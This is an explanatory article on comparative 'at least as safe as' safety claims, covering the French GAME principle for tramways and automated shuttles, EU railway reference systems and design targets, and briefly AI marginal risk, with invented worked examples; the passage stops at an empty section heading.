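# Comparative safety claims: what "at least as safe as" means, from the French GAME principle to marginal risk for AI models

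## What a comparative safety claim says

A comparative safety claim is a claim that one system's risk is no higher than that of something else. A railway claims that its new signalling keeps passengers at least as safe as the old signalling did. A carmaker claims that its automated car injures fewer people than human drivers do, and an AI developer claims that its new model adds little to the danger that existing models already pose. The baseline is what the new system's risk is compared with, and it can be another system, a population, a death rate or a state of the world. The baseline and the unit over which people count the harm vary between fields, even though the phrase "at least as safe as" hardly changes, so two parties can agree on the phrase and disagree about what it permits.

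### The safety case and its top-level claim

Many such claims belong to a safety case, which *Safety Case*, an entry in the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, defines as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, connects Europe's adoption of safety cases with disasters such as the one on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Operators who had previously shown safety by complying with the regulator's codes now had to make the argument themselves. Kelly asks only that a system be "acceptably" safe, because nobody can reach absolute safety, and he ties the argument to a context, because almost anything, even a house-brick, is dangerous in the wrong one. Whoever makes the case bears the burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts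 from the assumption that a system is unsafe until convincing arguments show otherwise.

The argument uses sub-claims, tests and analyses to support a single top-level claim, such as "this shuttle service is acceptably safe". That claim means little on its own, so the *Safety Case Development Manual* from EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic organisation, requires it to be accompanied by safety criteria that define "safe". A safety claim is comparative when its criterion is a comparison.

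### Risk, hazard and exposure

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) takes its technical vocabulary from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm and its severity.

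Their example is an automated vehicle that may fail to brake for a pedestrian. The probability of harm depends on how often the vehicle fails to brake, how much time it spends near pedestrians, and how likely it is that somebody can still avert the collision. A vehicle that often fails to brake would not injure any pedestrians if it drove only on an empty test track.

Exposure is the unit over which harm is counted in a comparison, such as kilometres, hours, trips, person-years or time spent near pedestrians. Ten injuries are hard to interpret without knowing whether they happened over a million kilometres or a billion. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines the risk of an automated vehicle as the crash probability times the consequences times the exposure, summed over every traffic scenario in the vehicle's operating domain. Two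 vehicles can therefore have the same total risk even if one has many light collisions and the other has a few fatal ones.

### Absolute and comparative criteria

An absolute criterion is a numerical limit. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives an aviation example of at most one lateral runway excursion, in which an aircraft leaves the pavement sideways, per million taxi operations. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk acceptance criteria* quotes one from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year.

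A comparative criterion names a reference instead. EU Regulation 2017/373 obliges providers of air traffic services to set criteria which predict that their system, after a change, "will be as safe as it was before the change". Nobody has to know a target figure to understand that sentence, though somebody does have to know how safe the system was before. (EUROCONTROL also recognises a third kind of criterion, that risk be as low as reasonably practicable. It needs neither a target nor a reference, and often appears alongside the other two.)

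EUROCONTROL generally prefers absolute criteria, because meeting them does not depend on proof of past safety. It accepts a relative argument for a change to a service if there is a well-defined baseline from before the change and someone can show, or at least reasonably assume, that it was safe. For an ongoing service, it wants an absolute criterion to come first.

Plateaux (2020) interprets the European regulation similarly in *L’application du règlement d’exécution (UE) 2017/373 IR ATM/ANS*, a note from the French civil aviation authority's technical service. A comparison with the past may suffice in simple cases, where the change brings no new risks and the starting point was safe enough. In other cases, the provider will probably need an absolute analysis as well. The provider always needs an overall absolute objective.

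Absolute and comparative criteria are harder to separate in practice than on paper. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that one of its own regulatory schemes, usually treated as absolute, is a quantified version of the objective that risk should not rise above its historical level. UN and EU rules for automated vehicles also contain a comparison. They require freedom from "unreasonable" risk, and Nolte and colleagues point out that both sets of rules define this as risk above that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Because the baseline is in the definitions, the requirement looks like a fixed standard when read alone.

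### The general form

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, draw the same distinction for AI. Their "absolute safety claim" is that a system is acceptably safe for, say, summarising documents in approved business settings. Their "marginal safety claim" is that the system is at least as safe as the previous version, or as some other comparator, on relevant misuse benchmarks. Written out in full, a claim of the second sort has this form:

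risk of system S ≤ risk of baseline B + margin m

for a stated harm, population, exposure unit, set of operating conditions and period, and with a stated confidence. Each of these is a slot that somebody has to fill.

- The system S is a particular version in a particular configuration. After a software update it is a different S.
- The baseline B has to be specific enough for a stranger to measure its risk. "Public transport" will not do, but "the buses on this town's routes in 2025" will.
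- The harm may be death, serious injury or any collision at all, and a system can improve on one while it gets worse on another.
- The population settles whose harm counts: passengers only, or also staff and people in the street.
- The exposure unit is the denominator. During the consultation on the European air-traffic rule, commenters warned that assumptions about risk per operating hour, per flight hour or per number of flights must still hold after the change, or else someone must convert them.
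- The operating conditions include roads, weather, speeds and users. If S runs only in daylight and B runs all night, the comparison is partly one between day and night.
- The period says which years the baseline's figures come from and for how long the claim about S is supposed to hold.
- The margin m is the amount by which S may be worse and still pass. It can be zero. It can also be negative, and then S has to be better than B by that amount.
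- The confidence is there because nobody knows either risk exactly. Lee and colleagues give the example of an error rate no higher than the human one "at 95 % confidence".

An example from the car industry shows how much the slots can conceal. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case in ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that can arise even when nothing in the car has malfunctioned. Automatic emergency braking sometimes brakes for an obstacle that is not there, which risks a collision from behind. The criterion is that such false braking must be no more likely than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. The baseline is the average distance between collisions, which is the distance all vehicles drive in a year divided by the number of rear-end collisions that year. A safety factor above one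 can make the requirement stricter, as a negative margin would.

The left side of this inequality counts false brakings and the right side counts collisions, though most readers would probably take "no more likely than human rear-end collisions" to compare collisions with collisions. Since not every false braking ends in a crash, the comparison is stricter than it looks. The argument behind it is that the system should not cause more potential collisions than it could prevent. By that standard the baseline is too lenient, because it includes rear-end collisions that emergency braking cannot prevent. Betschinske and colleagues note both effects, which readers could not tell from the inequality alone.

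The meaning of a comparative claim also depends on whether S must be "no worse" than B, "equivalent" to it or "better". "No worse" is one-sided, so S may be riskier than B by at most m, or safer by any amount. "Equivalent", taken strictly, is two-sided. The risks must be within m of each other in either direction, so a far safer system would fail. No regulator wants that result, and in safety rules "equivalent" usually means "no worse". Plateaux, for instance, reads the regulation's "as safe as" as "at least as safe as". "Better" requires more than either, since the evidence has to show that S is actually safer than B. People can easily read the same rule in different ways. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, paraphrases the French rule GAMAB ("globally at least as good") as being no more dangerous than what already exists, while Haugen and Rausand read the same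 words as requiring continuous improvement.

### A shuttle and a bus

Suppose a town is thinking of replacing its buses with small automated shuttles. The harm we compare is serious injury to anyone, on board or in the street. All the numbers are invented, and we assume they come from service long enough that chance can be ignored.

| | Bus | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries per million vehicle-kilometres | 0.40 | 0.10 |
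| Average number of passengers on board | 20 | 2.5 |
| Serious injuries per million passenger-kilometres | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The bottom row is the top row divided by the middle one. The shuttle is four times safer than the bus per vehicle-kilometre but twice as dangerous per passenger-kilometre, because it carries only an eighth as many people on average. The manufacturer's claim that the shuttle is safer than the bus and a local newspaper's claim that it is more dangerous would both be arithmetically correct.

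Which of them is useful depends on what the town plans to do. Suppose the buses drive 100 million kilometres a year, provide two billion passenger-kilometres and cause 40 serious injuries. The shuttles would have to drive 800 million kilometres to carry the same people the same distances, and they would cause 80 serious injuries. If the town instead replaces each bus with one shuttle and keeps the timetable, the shuttles cause only 10 serious injuries, but seven-eighths of the passengers no longer fit. Those passengers will drive, cycle or stay at home, and the comparison leaves out any injuries they suffer on the way.

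The result changes again if exposure is measured in vehicle-hours. If the buses average 20 kilometres an hour and the shuttles 10, the shuttle's injury rate per vehicle-hour is an eighth of the bus's. These comparisons differ only in the measure of exposure, which is the part of the claim that a press release is most likely to leave out.

### Why regulators and developers like comparisons

To set an absolute criterion, somebody has to write down how much death or injury is acceptable. *Risk criteria* (2017), by the consultancy DNV, says the numerical values represent an organisation's own judgement of what risk is acceptable, which technical advice can guide but not determine. A regulator who writes "no worse than the buses" never has to publish such a figure, but the criterion still implies one. In the town above it is 40 serious injuries a year, and anyone who accepts the criterion has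 accepted that number, perhaps without having seen it.

A comparative claim also relies on earlier acceptance of the baseline. Haugen and Rausand describe the underlying assumption that risks society already accepts, if only implicitly, should be acceptable in the future too. People ride buses and the authorities license them, so a new system that is no more dangerous should also be acceptable. This argument is sensible when the baseline has been through some process of acceptance, but for AI that is often doubtful. Lee and colleagues observe that developers evaluate many AI systems against human or automated systems that nobody ever formally certified. In their review of 112 studies of safety cases, comparative claims often relied on a baseline without defining its "assurance status", meaning whether anyone had established that it was safe.

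There are also practical reasons to make a comparative claim. EUROCONTROL mentions situations in which no regulator has set a target, and others in which nobody can say what share of an overall target one piece of equipment should get. A comparison with last year avoids both problems, provided that last year's risk is known. But when the European rule was in preparation, air navigation providers, who would have to do the measuring, mostly opposed "at least as safe as before". The French provider, DSNA, dismissed it as an academic notion that cannot be measured. The European regulator kept the comparison but added a separate requirement that a change must not create an unacceptable risk.

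### The main criteria of this form

The French rule GAME (GAMAB is a closely related wording) requires the overall safety of a new or changed transport system to be at least equivalent to the existing level. The EU's common safety method for railway changes (CSM-RA) allows a comparison with a reference system, which is a system already in use whose safety is accepted. Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) lets a new technical system add only a small fraction to the lowest death rate of any age group. Haugen and Rausand count deaths from technological causes, such as work, machines, transport and sport, in that rate. A positive risk balance requires automated driving to cause less harm overall than human driving. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) links this requirement to the German Ethics Commission's 2017 recommendations. Marginal risk is the risk that an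 AI model adds beyond what existing technology already makes possible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many AI organisations increasingly rely on it, whereas most mature safety-critical industries check a system against acceptability criteria that they set beforehand.

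## The French GAME principle

GAME stands for *globalement au moins équivalent* ("globally at least equivalent") and GAMAB for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). The phrase "as good" does not specify in what respect. French law uses the GAME wording and ties it more specifically to the "overall level of safety".

The rule is article 3 of the French government's *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* (2017), on the safety of guided public transport, which here means metros and tramways. Main-line railways have their own decree, and *Décret n° 2017-439* (2017) has a similar clause for local freight tracks. The principle is older than both decrees. STRMTG, the state technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, published its first guide to it in 2006 and the third version, *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)*, in 2022. The guide is not binding,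 but the authorities presume that a project that follows it complies with the law.

Article 3 applies to any new system and to any modified part of an existing one. The overall level of safety for users, operating staff and third parties must be at least equivalent to either the existing level, taking account of how the state of the art has evolved, or the level that comparable systems achieve, taking account of operating experience with them.

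### Article 3, phrase by phrase

Because the decree refers to an "overall" level of safety, a designer can compensate for a weakness in one part of the system with a strength in another. If a tram's windscreen pillar hides pedestrians, the manufacturer can add a camera, or the operator can slow the trams near stops. STRMTG accepts such compensation if the applicant justifies it, but only between some kinds of accident. The applicant also cannot count the safety gained when people switch from cars to the tram. In the guide, "overall" also means that the system must be assessed as a whole, because its parts interact with each other and with the surrounding streets in ways unique to that system. Safe doors, brakes and signals are therefore not enough to show that a tramway is safe until somebody has also examined how they work together.

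The claim covers the safety of "users, operating staff and third parties", and third parties include pedestrians and car drivers. STRMTG's guide covers fewer people than the decree. It includes third parties and everyone on board, including the driver, but leaves out the occupational safety of operating and maintenance staff. The demonstration may therefore omit a mechanic who gets hurt in the depot, even though the decree protects mechanics. Article 3 does not specify whether each of the three groups must be as safe as before, or only all of them together.

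STRMTG interprets "at least equivalent" as non-regression, so the margin is zero. The article does not specify a unit of exposure, a level of confidence or a definition of harm. The guide defines harm as death or injury among the people carried or third parties.

The baseline is the most loosely worded part of the principle. For a modified line, the "existing level" can be the safety level of the same line before the works. A new line has no earlier safety level, so it has to be compared with a similar system. But the text joins the two baselines with "or", so an operator modernising a metro from 1985 could in principle compare it with either the metro as it stands or a newer one elsewhere, which would usually be the stricter baseline.

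The clause about the state of the art limits this freedom. STRMTG defines the *règles de l'art* as common technical rules, such as standards, technical guides and its own recommendations, as distinct from binding regulation. Grammatically, this clause in article 3 qualifies only the existing level, and the clause about operating experience qualifies only the comparable systems, but STRMTG applies both to whichever reference the applicant uses. An applicant who copies a twenty-year-old tramway design therefore has to account for everything added to the standards since then. This gives some support to Haugen and Rausand's reading of GAMAB as a duty of continuous improvement, which the phrase "at least equivalent" would not support on its own.

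The technical rules for a new line are fixed at the stage of the preliminary safety file, which the applicant submits before the works begin, so that they do not change during construction. When the prefect, the state's representative in the area, approves the file, the approval also covers the set of rules that applies to the project. The approval lapses if the works do not start within two years, so an applicant cannot keep an old set of rules indefinitely.

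Operating experience (*retour d'expérience*) must be favourable, which STRMTG defines as having revealed no safety defect through an accident or near-accident. This is a weak test if the experience is short. If a defect causes one accident every ten years on average, the chance of seeing no such accident in two years is about 82 per cent. Near-accidents are more frequent, so they make the test more informative if staff report them.

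Finally, the claim has to hold for the system's whole life. The French government's decree requires an independent qualified body to assess whether the system's design, construction and operation will meet the objective of article 3 throughout that life. Once the system is running, the transport authority, the operator and those in charge of the roads must maintain the level of safety.

### Three means of demonstration

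Binding technical regulation comes before everything else. Where it exists the project must follow it, and can depart from it only if the regulation itself provides for exceptions. Beyond that, STRMTG recognises three means of demonstration:

- A. The applicant shows that the system conforms to relevant recognised rules, for example a European standard for doors.
- B. Where no such rules apply, the applicant may compare the system with an existing one that provides comparable services or functions. STRMTG calls this the *approche par écarts*, or comparison by differences.
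- C. Where the applicant uses neither A nor B, an explicit risk analysis has to show, for each potential accident, that the system meets a safety objective set beforehand. The method can be that of EN 50126-1, a railway standard, or another recognised one.

A project can combine all three methods. Innovations need the third, since by definition they have no reference system, but an applicant may also choose it by preference. The order is somewhat flexible, because an applicant may depart from a recognised rule by justifying that the alternative is equivalent. An applicant may also use another method if an independent assessor has examined it and the state's inspectors formally accept it.

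STRMTG considers an exclusively quantitative demonstration, one that calculates and compares the risks of the new and old tramways, unsuitable for a whole system because the factors are too many and too complex. Such a demonstration may be the best method for a single function, such as the braking command.

There is good reason for this caution. The risk of a tramway depends on how pedestrians, cyclists and drivers behave at dozens of junctions, and a total built from guesses about their behaviour would look far more precise than it is. But without a total, the "overall level of safety" has no number. If a designer accepts slightly longer stopping distances in exchange for better visibility, engineers have to judge whether the visibility makes up for the longer distances, and two competent engineers may disagree.

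### Choosing a reference system

The rules for choosing a reference matter only for means B, but there they matter a great deal, since the reference fixes the level of safety to reach. STRMTG hesitates to lay down absolute rules and lists principles to take into account:

- The reference has been in operation for at least two years, with favourable experience. A recently commissioned system is preferable.
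- It is of the same type. A metro needs a metro as its reference and a tramway needs a tramway, with some latitude for functions that several types share.
- It is comparable in function and in operating conditions, and relevant to the safety objective.
- It is in France or, failing that, in another EU country or a state that applies equivalent rules under an agreement with the EU.
- The applicant identifies it by the time the principles of the demonstration are settled, so nobody can go looking for a more convenient baseline afterwards.

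A foreign reference is acceptable on the same terms as a French one if an independent body approved or accredited by France has assessed it against rules that the French authorities recognise. Otherwise the authorities decide case by case.

An applicant may use different references for different subsystems, such as one tramway for the vehicles and another for the signalling. STRMTG prefers to keep the number of references small, because subsystems taken from different tramways may never have worked together. In that case, experience with each subsystem provides no evidence about the connection between them.

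Even a reference that meets the formal conditions may not be enough. STRMTG insists that conformity with a system already in service is not necessarily sufficient, because proving equivalence to an unsatisfactory system cannot justify opening a new one. If a tramway derails twice a year, a second tramway that derails as often is at least as safe, but that does not justify opening it.

But GAME alone cannot determine which systems are satisfactory. If a reference system were satisfactory only because it was equivalent to an older one, the older system would need the same justification, and so on back to the first tramway. STRMTG ends this regress by using the accident record, the current technical rules and the judgement of the state's inspectors as conditions on the reference system, none of which is a comparison with another tramway.

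### A new tramway, difference by difference

Suppose a French city plans a new tramway with a vehicle that has run in another French city for six years without revealing any safety defect. The cities and figures are invented, but the steps follow the guide.

The applicant begins with whatever the rules already cover. The guide gives the example of detecting obstacles in the vehicle doors. The applicant closes this item with a document proving that the doors conform to the standard EN 14752, without comparing them with the older tramway.

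For the remaining vehicle functions, the applicant proposes the older tramway as the reference and needs the state's inspectors to accept it. The applicant must then know that tramway thoroughly, including the limits within which it has been safe, because six good years on gentle slopes are weak evidence of safety on steep ones. Next, the applicant must list every difference between the two systems in technology, use and maintenance, and give reasons for believing that the list is complete.

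| Difference from the reference | What could get worse | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest slope 8% instead of 6% | Stopping distance downhill | Lower speed limit on the slope, braking tests before opening |
| Vehicle 43 m long instead of 33 m | The driver's view of the rear doors | Additional cameras |
| Wheel inspection every 30,000 km instead of 20,000 km | Detection of wear, hence risk of derailment | Return to 20,000 km |
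| Fire standard revised since the older tramway opened | Fire resistance of the interior | New materials, or a justified departure from the standard |

The third difference lies outside the vehicle, since two identical trams can have different risks if one operator inspects the wheels less often. The fourth exists only because the state of the art has changed, and comparing only the two vehicles would not have revealed it.

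The older tramway is little help in assessing the street layout. STRMTG warns that comparing systems does not always make sense for the way a tramway fits into a city, because traffic, speeds and road users depend on the place. The applicant therefore has to examine the new tramway's junctions without relying on the comparison. If the new trams have a function that no standard covers and no older tram has, such as an automatic braking aid, that function needs an explicit risk analysis.

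The safety files must include all this and a full description of the new system, not only the differences. A qualified body independent of the project assesses the files. The prefect approves the preliminary file before construction and authorises the service before opening. If the prefect does not answer within three months of receiving a complete file, the silence counts as a refusal under the French decree.

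The method spares applicants from proving the same things again, but its weak point is the list of differences. A difference that nobody notices goes unaddressed, and several differences that are each harmless may not be harmless together. For example, a longer tram is also heavier, which matters more on a steeper slope.

The comparison can continue after opening. If the city orders more trams of the same model, they need a new safety design file only if they differ substantially from the first series (STRMTG, 2017). The government amended the decree in 2025, but STRMTG's *Modifications du décret STPG* (2025) confirms that analysing the differences remains the practice for repeated designs. Each order can then serve as the reference for the next, so the baseline can drift.

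The same amendment now lets an applicant test an innovative vehicle, without passengers, on a line already in service before applying to put the vehicle into service. The applicant must show that the test maintains the level of safety of third parties and the line's users. This is a smaller comparative claim, and its baseline is the same line on a day without the test.

### Automated road transport

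A 2021 decree extended the principle to automated road transport, and the rule is now article R. 3152-2 of the French transport code. According to the carmakers' association CCFA (2026), France's provisions on automated mobility took effect on 1 September 2022 and have covered goods transport since November 2024.

The wording is almost that of article 3, but adds that the comparison must take account of the traffic conditions that are reasonably foreseeable on the route or in the area. The addition matters because the "system" consists of automated vehicles and their technical installations on a predefined route or in a predefined area, together with the rules for operating and maintaining them. The same shuttle on two routes therefore counts as two systems, and each route needs its own safety analysis.

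STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) keeps the three means, now called types 1, 2 and 3, and still gives priority to recognised rules. For type 2, the reference must be an automated road system with at least two years of service. A French town replacing its buses with automated shuttles therefore cannot use the buses as its reference system, however well it knows their accident record. There is an exception for components that the buses and shuttles share, such as a door mechanism, if the qualified body accepts it.

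This condition is hard to meet in a young field, because few automated services have run for two years, and fewer still under comparable conditions. Where it is established that no comparable system exists, the transport code allows a specific safety study that follows the state of the art to establish the level of safety instead.

That study is type 3. The applicant first sets out the system's functions and safe states, such as a controlled stop, and then looks for everything that could go wrong, including fires, collisions, vehicles leaving the road and passengers trapped in doors. For each hazard, the applicant considers the consequences and whether the absence of a driver or other onboard staff makes them worse. An established technical standard from another field may already cover the hazard. For example, STRMTG cites a railway fire-protection standard, which a designer could use for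 a shuttle after showing that it is suitable.

If no outside standard fits, the applicant needs an explicit safety objective, such as a maximum number of events per kilometre or per hour for each level of severity. STRMTG derives this objective from the accident records of other transport systems in service and adds a safety margin, because the technology is new and the public is sensitive to its accidents. This makes m negative in the general form of a comparative claim. The applicant then divides the objective among the system's functions and components, down to the share allowed for each sensor or computer.

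The town could not use the buses or human drivers as a reference system, but their accident figures can help set the number that the shuttles must beat. This is less direct than comparison with a reference system and leaves more room for choice, since someone has to select the transport systems, the years and the kinds of road. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025), a 122-page supplement intended mainly for type 3 analyses, includes an annex of reference accident figures. Its length suggests that, for now, studies of automated vehicles are more often done without a reference system than with one.

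### Whether GAME is still a comparison

When recognised rules take priority, an applicant can demonstrate much of GAME without comparing the new system with any other. The tramway's doors passed because they met EN 14752, so no one needed data on how often older doors injure people. STRMTG acknowledges that the question of a reference system really arises only under means B. In the guide for automated road transport, it considers that question settled wherever a relevant technical standard exists.

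Meeting a standard can arguably be called a comparison, because standards record what engineers have learned from existing systems. Article 3 ties the existing level of safety to the state of the art, so a system that meets today's standards should be about as safe as today's good systems. That is plausible for doors and brakes, which engineers have long standardised, but it is an assumption about the standard that the applicant does not have to test.

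The assumption fails when an existing system is better than the standard requires. Suppose a tramway's doors can detect a child's finger, the standard requires them only to detect a hand, and the operator replaces them with cheaper doors that just meet the standard. The new doors pass under means A of the guide, because STRMTG treats recognised rules as the minimum level that needs no further justification. But under the wording of article 3 of the decree, they should fail if nothing else on the tramway improves, since the existing level of safety was higher.

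STRMTG defines equivalence for tramways as non-regression from a safety objective set beforehand, and for automated road transport as non-regression from the safety of comparable existing systems. The tramway objective could come from a standard, an older tramway or a calculated target. The road definition sounds more comparative, but comparable systems are hardest to find in automated road transport.

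GAME sets a comparative legal objective, but applicants only sometimes use a comparison to show that they have met it. "Globally at least equivalent" can mean that a system meets current standards, that it is no worse than a particular tramway, or that its risk stays below a target drawn from accident records. A single project may rely on all three for different parts, so the phrase has a definite meaning only once the applicant has disclosed which one it used for each part.

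## Reference systems in EU railway law

Railways across the EU have their own comparative rule. A company that changes something on the railway follows the common safety method (CSM-RA), which mostly assesses the change one hazard at a time. The method is set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*. *Lessons learned from 10 years of using the CSM* (European Union Agency for Railways, 2021) dates the first version to July 2010, when it applied only to technical changes. Since 2012 it has also covered operational and organisational changes. The agency's glossary entry *Risk evaluation* lists Regulation 2015/1136, which revised the numerical targets, as the latest amendment.

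The company responsible for the change, called the "proposer", can be a train operator, an infrastructure manager, a maintenance company or a manufacturer. The proposer decides whether the change is big enough for the full method, chooses how to judge each hazard, and at the end declares in writing that it has controlled all the identified risks to an acceptable level.

### When a change counts as significant

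The full method applies only to significant changes. Unless a national rule defines the term, the proposer decides by expert judgement, using six criteria:

- the credible worst case if the changed system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it
- novelty, either for the whole sector or just for the company
- complexity
- inability to monitor the change in service and intervene
- inability to go back to the old system
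- additionality, which means the other recent safety-related changes to the same system that the proposer judged not significant.

The criteria have no scores or weights. If the proposer decides that a change is not significant, the regulation requires only documents that justify the decision. Dragan Jovicic of the European Union Agency for Railways and three co-authors interpret the duty more strictly in *10 years of experience from using the CSMRA* (Jovicic, Gracey and colleagues, 2021), a set of answers to webinar questions. They say the proposer must still identify and control the risks of such a change and is exempt only from the independent assessment. They also acknowledge that deciding whether a change is significant is subjective. A vehicle that needs a new authorisation must always go through the process, but an infrastructure manager can avoid it by deciding that a change to the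 track or signals is not significant.

Additionality is meant to stop a company from splitting one big change into several small ones. Suppose an operator raises the speed below which its train doors unlock, doubles the interval between door inspections, and then buys a cheaper door motor. Each change may look minor, but the operator must take the first two into account when it judges the significance of the third.

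The rule gives no formula for combining the changes. It also does not define "recent", so an operator that waits long enough may be able to leave out the first change. It sets no limit on how much worse the doors may become in total. It determines only whether the latest change needs the full method, and it does not expressly require the operator to reopen the earlier decisions. Baseline creep can therefore continue even if each change passes the test.

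### Hazards and the three principles

For a significant change, the proposer first defines the system, including its boundary and its interfaces with the rest of the railway. A competent team then identifies all reasonably foreseeable hazards and enters them in a hazard record, along with who must control each one. The team does not have to analyse a hazard further if its risk is so small that no further measure would be reasonable, provided that these "broadly acceptable" risks together stay below a defined proportion of the overall risk. The regulation does not fix the proportion.

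The proposer has three ways to show that the risk from any other hazard is acceptable, which the regulation calls risk acceptance principles:

- Codes of practice. The system follows written rules that the railway sector widely recognises and that are relevant to the hazard. EU technical specifications and notified national rules can serve as codes.
- A similar reference system. The new system is compared with one already in use.
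- Explicit risk estimation. The proposer estimates the risk, in numbers or in words, and compares it with a criterion from EU or national rules.

The EU's risk acceptance principles resemble STRMTG's three means of demonstration, but STRMTG gives recognised rules priority. The EU method has no order of priority (Jovicic, 2017, *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)*), although the proposer must still comply with applicable technical specifications and national rules. The independent assessor is not allowed to impose a principle. The proposer can therefore choose a comparative or an absolute test for a given hazard.

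### What makes a reference system acceptable

The regulation sets four conditions on a reference system:

- It has "already been proven in-use to have an acceptable safety level", and the country making the change would still approve it today.
- It has similar functions and interfaces.
- Its operating conditions are similar.
- Its environmental conditions are similar.

The first condition limits the choice of baseline the most. A signalling system from 1970 may have an excellent record, but it cannot serve as the baseline if today's authorities would refuse it. The regulation joins the two halves of this condition with "therefore", as if approval today followed from a good record, but a system with a clean record can have a design that current rules forbid. The sensible reading is that the proposer has to show both that the system has a good record and that it would be approved today.

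The conditions leave a lot to judgement. They set no minimum time in service, whereas STRMTG asks for two years, and they do not define "similar" or "acceptable".

If the reference meets the conditions, the risks from the hazards it covers count as acceptable. The proposer derives safety requirements for the new system from the reference system's safety analyses or safety records, enters them in the hazard record, and then has to demonstrate that the new system fulfils them. This doesn't require a risk figure, such as the number of people the reference system injures per year. But anything missing from the old analysis will probably be missing from the new system's requirements too.

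Hazard identification is also shorter, because the proposer can limit it to checking that the reference is relevant and finding where the new system deviates from it. For those deviations, the proposer must show that the new system is at least as safe as the reference, using another reference system, a code of practice or an explicit estimate.

If the proposer cannot show this, the change can still be accepted, but the regulation requires additional safety measures for the deviations, which the proposer identifies using one of the other two principles. The wording seems to allow a system first presented as "at least as safe as" an older one to be accepted because it meets a standard or a numerical target instead. Someone who hears only that the railway used a reference system would not know on which basis the system was accepted.

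### The harmonised design targets

Explicit estimation needs a criterion, and the regulation supplies one for some technical failures. If the failure of a function could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, the risk does not have to be reduced further once the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. "Directly" means that no other failure has to occur first. A catastrophic accident typically affects a large number of people and kills several. For a critical accident, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷ per operating hour.

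A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous operation. For a fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year, that is one failure every 200 years. The weaker target would allow the same fleet one failure every two years.

The choice of severity class therefore changes the requirement by a factor of 100, and countries have not always put the same accident in the same class. *A possible universal approach for risk assessments* (Bianco, Mariani and Schlatter, 2016) describes an Italian practice of treating a single death as catastrophic, whereas the railway standard EN 50126 classed it as critical.

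The targets apply to electrical, electronic and programmable systems, and the numbers cover random hardware failures. For programming mistakes and other systematic faults, the proposer must follow safety and quality processes whose strictness matches the target. The regulation forbids using the targets for purely mechanical systems or as an overall target for a country's railway.

The targets are absolute, but they have a comparative origin. Jovicic explains that they correspond to current railway safety levels, which are similar to those in civil aviation. A Member State can demand a stricter target through a notified national rule to maintain its existing level of safety. A proposer may also use a weaker target for a specific hazard after demonstrating that this maintains the existing level in the country concerned. The same door controller could therefore have to meet different targets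 in two countries because their older trains differ in safety.

### A train door that opens in motion

Take a new train whose doors might open while it is moving, and suppose the proposer considers each principle in turn.

EN 14752, the door standard from the tramway example, is a candidate code of practice. According to the British standards body BSI, its scope includes newly designed trams, metros and main-line trains. The proposer has to point to requirements in the standard that control this particular hazard, because conformity with the standard as a whole is not enough. For instance, the 2025 edition, CEN's *Railway applications* (2025), has clauses on mechanical strength, but a strong door will still open if its controller wrongly detects that the train has stopped. If some requirements do cover the hazard and the train meets them, the risk counts as acceptable without any estimate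 of how often the doors will open.

For the second principle, suppose an older train has used the same door controls for ten years and no door has opened while the train was moving. The proposer checks the four conditions and adopts the older train's safety requirements, for example that the doors stay locked above walking pace and that staff test the lock every day. If the new train measures its speed with a different sensor, that is a deviation, and the proposer has to show that the new sensor is at least as safe as the old one, perhaps by referring to a third train that already uses it.

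Suppose the older fleet had 1,000 trains and ran 50 million hours in total over those ten years. Even then, the chance of seeing no failure would be about 61 per cent if the true rate were 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the catastrophic target. The older train could therefore have a clean record and qualify as "proven in use" without anyone knowing whether it would pass the numerical test.

Jovicic's guide illustrates explicit estimation with an example from railway industry bodies. The example assumes a non-suburban train, so only a few people stand near the doors.

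| Failure | Possible accident | Target per operating hour |
|---|---|---|
| One door opens at a stop without authorisation | A passenger leaning on it falls out | 10⁻⁷ |
| All doors open at a stop without authorisation | Several passengers fall out | 10⁻⁹ |
| At least one door opens in motion | Several passengers fall, drawn out by the air flow | 10⁻⁹ |

A single door opening at a stop might endanger more people on a packed commuter train, so the target depends partly on the operating conditions.

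In the first design, a central controller collects the train's speed and the driver's authorisation and passes them to a controller at each door. A wrong signal from the central controller could open every door, so it needs 10⁻⁹, while each door controller needs 10⁻⁷. If all the door controllers rely on the same train-wide information, however, one programming error could open all the doors at once, and each controller may then have to meet the most demanding level. Local information, such as a sensor that detects a platform in front of the door, helps keep the controllers independent.

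Because 10⁻⁹ is difficult to achieve, the second design takes the speed signal directly from the measuring system. That signal can keep the doors shut even if the central controller fails, so the controllers no longer have to reach 10⁻⁹ on their own.

The first design seems to miss the target for a single door opening while the train is moving. The guide argues that the chance of several door controllers failing together is negligible, but one failed controller could open its own door. The target is 10⁻⁹, and the controller's figure is only 10⁻⁷. The guide does warn that its examples are illustrations, not complete risk assessments.

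### What the independent assessment body checks

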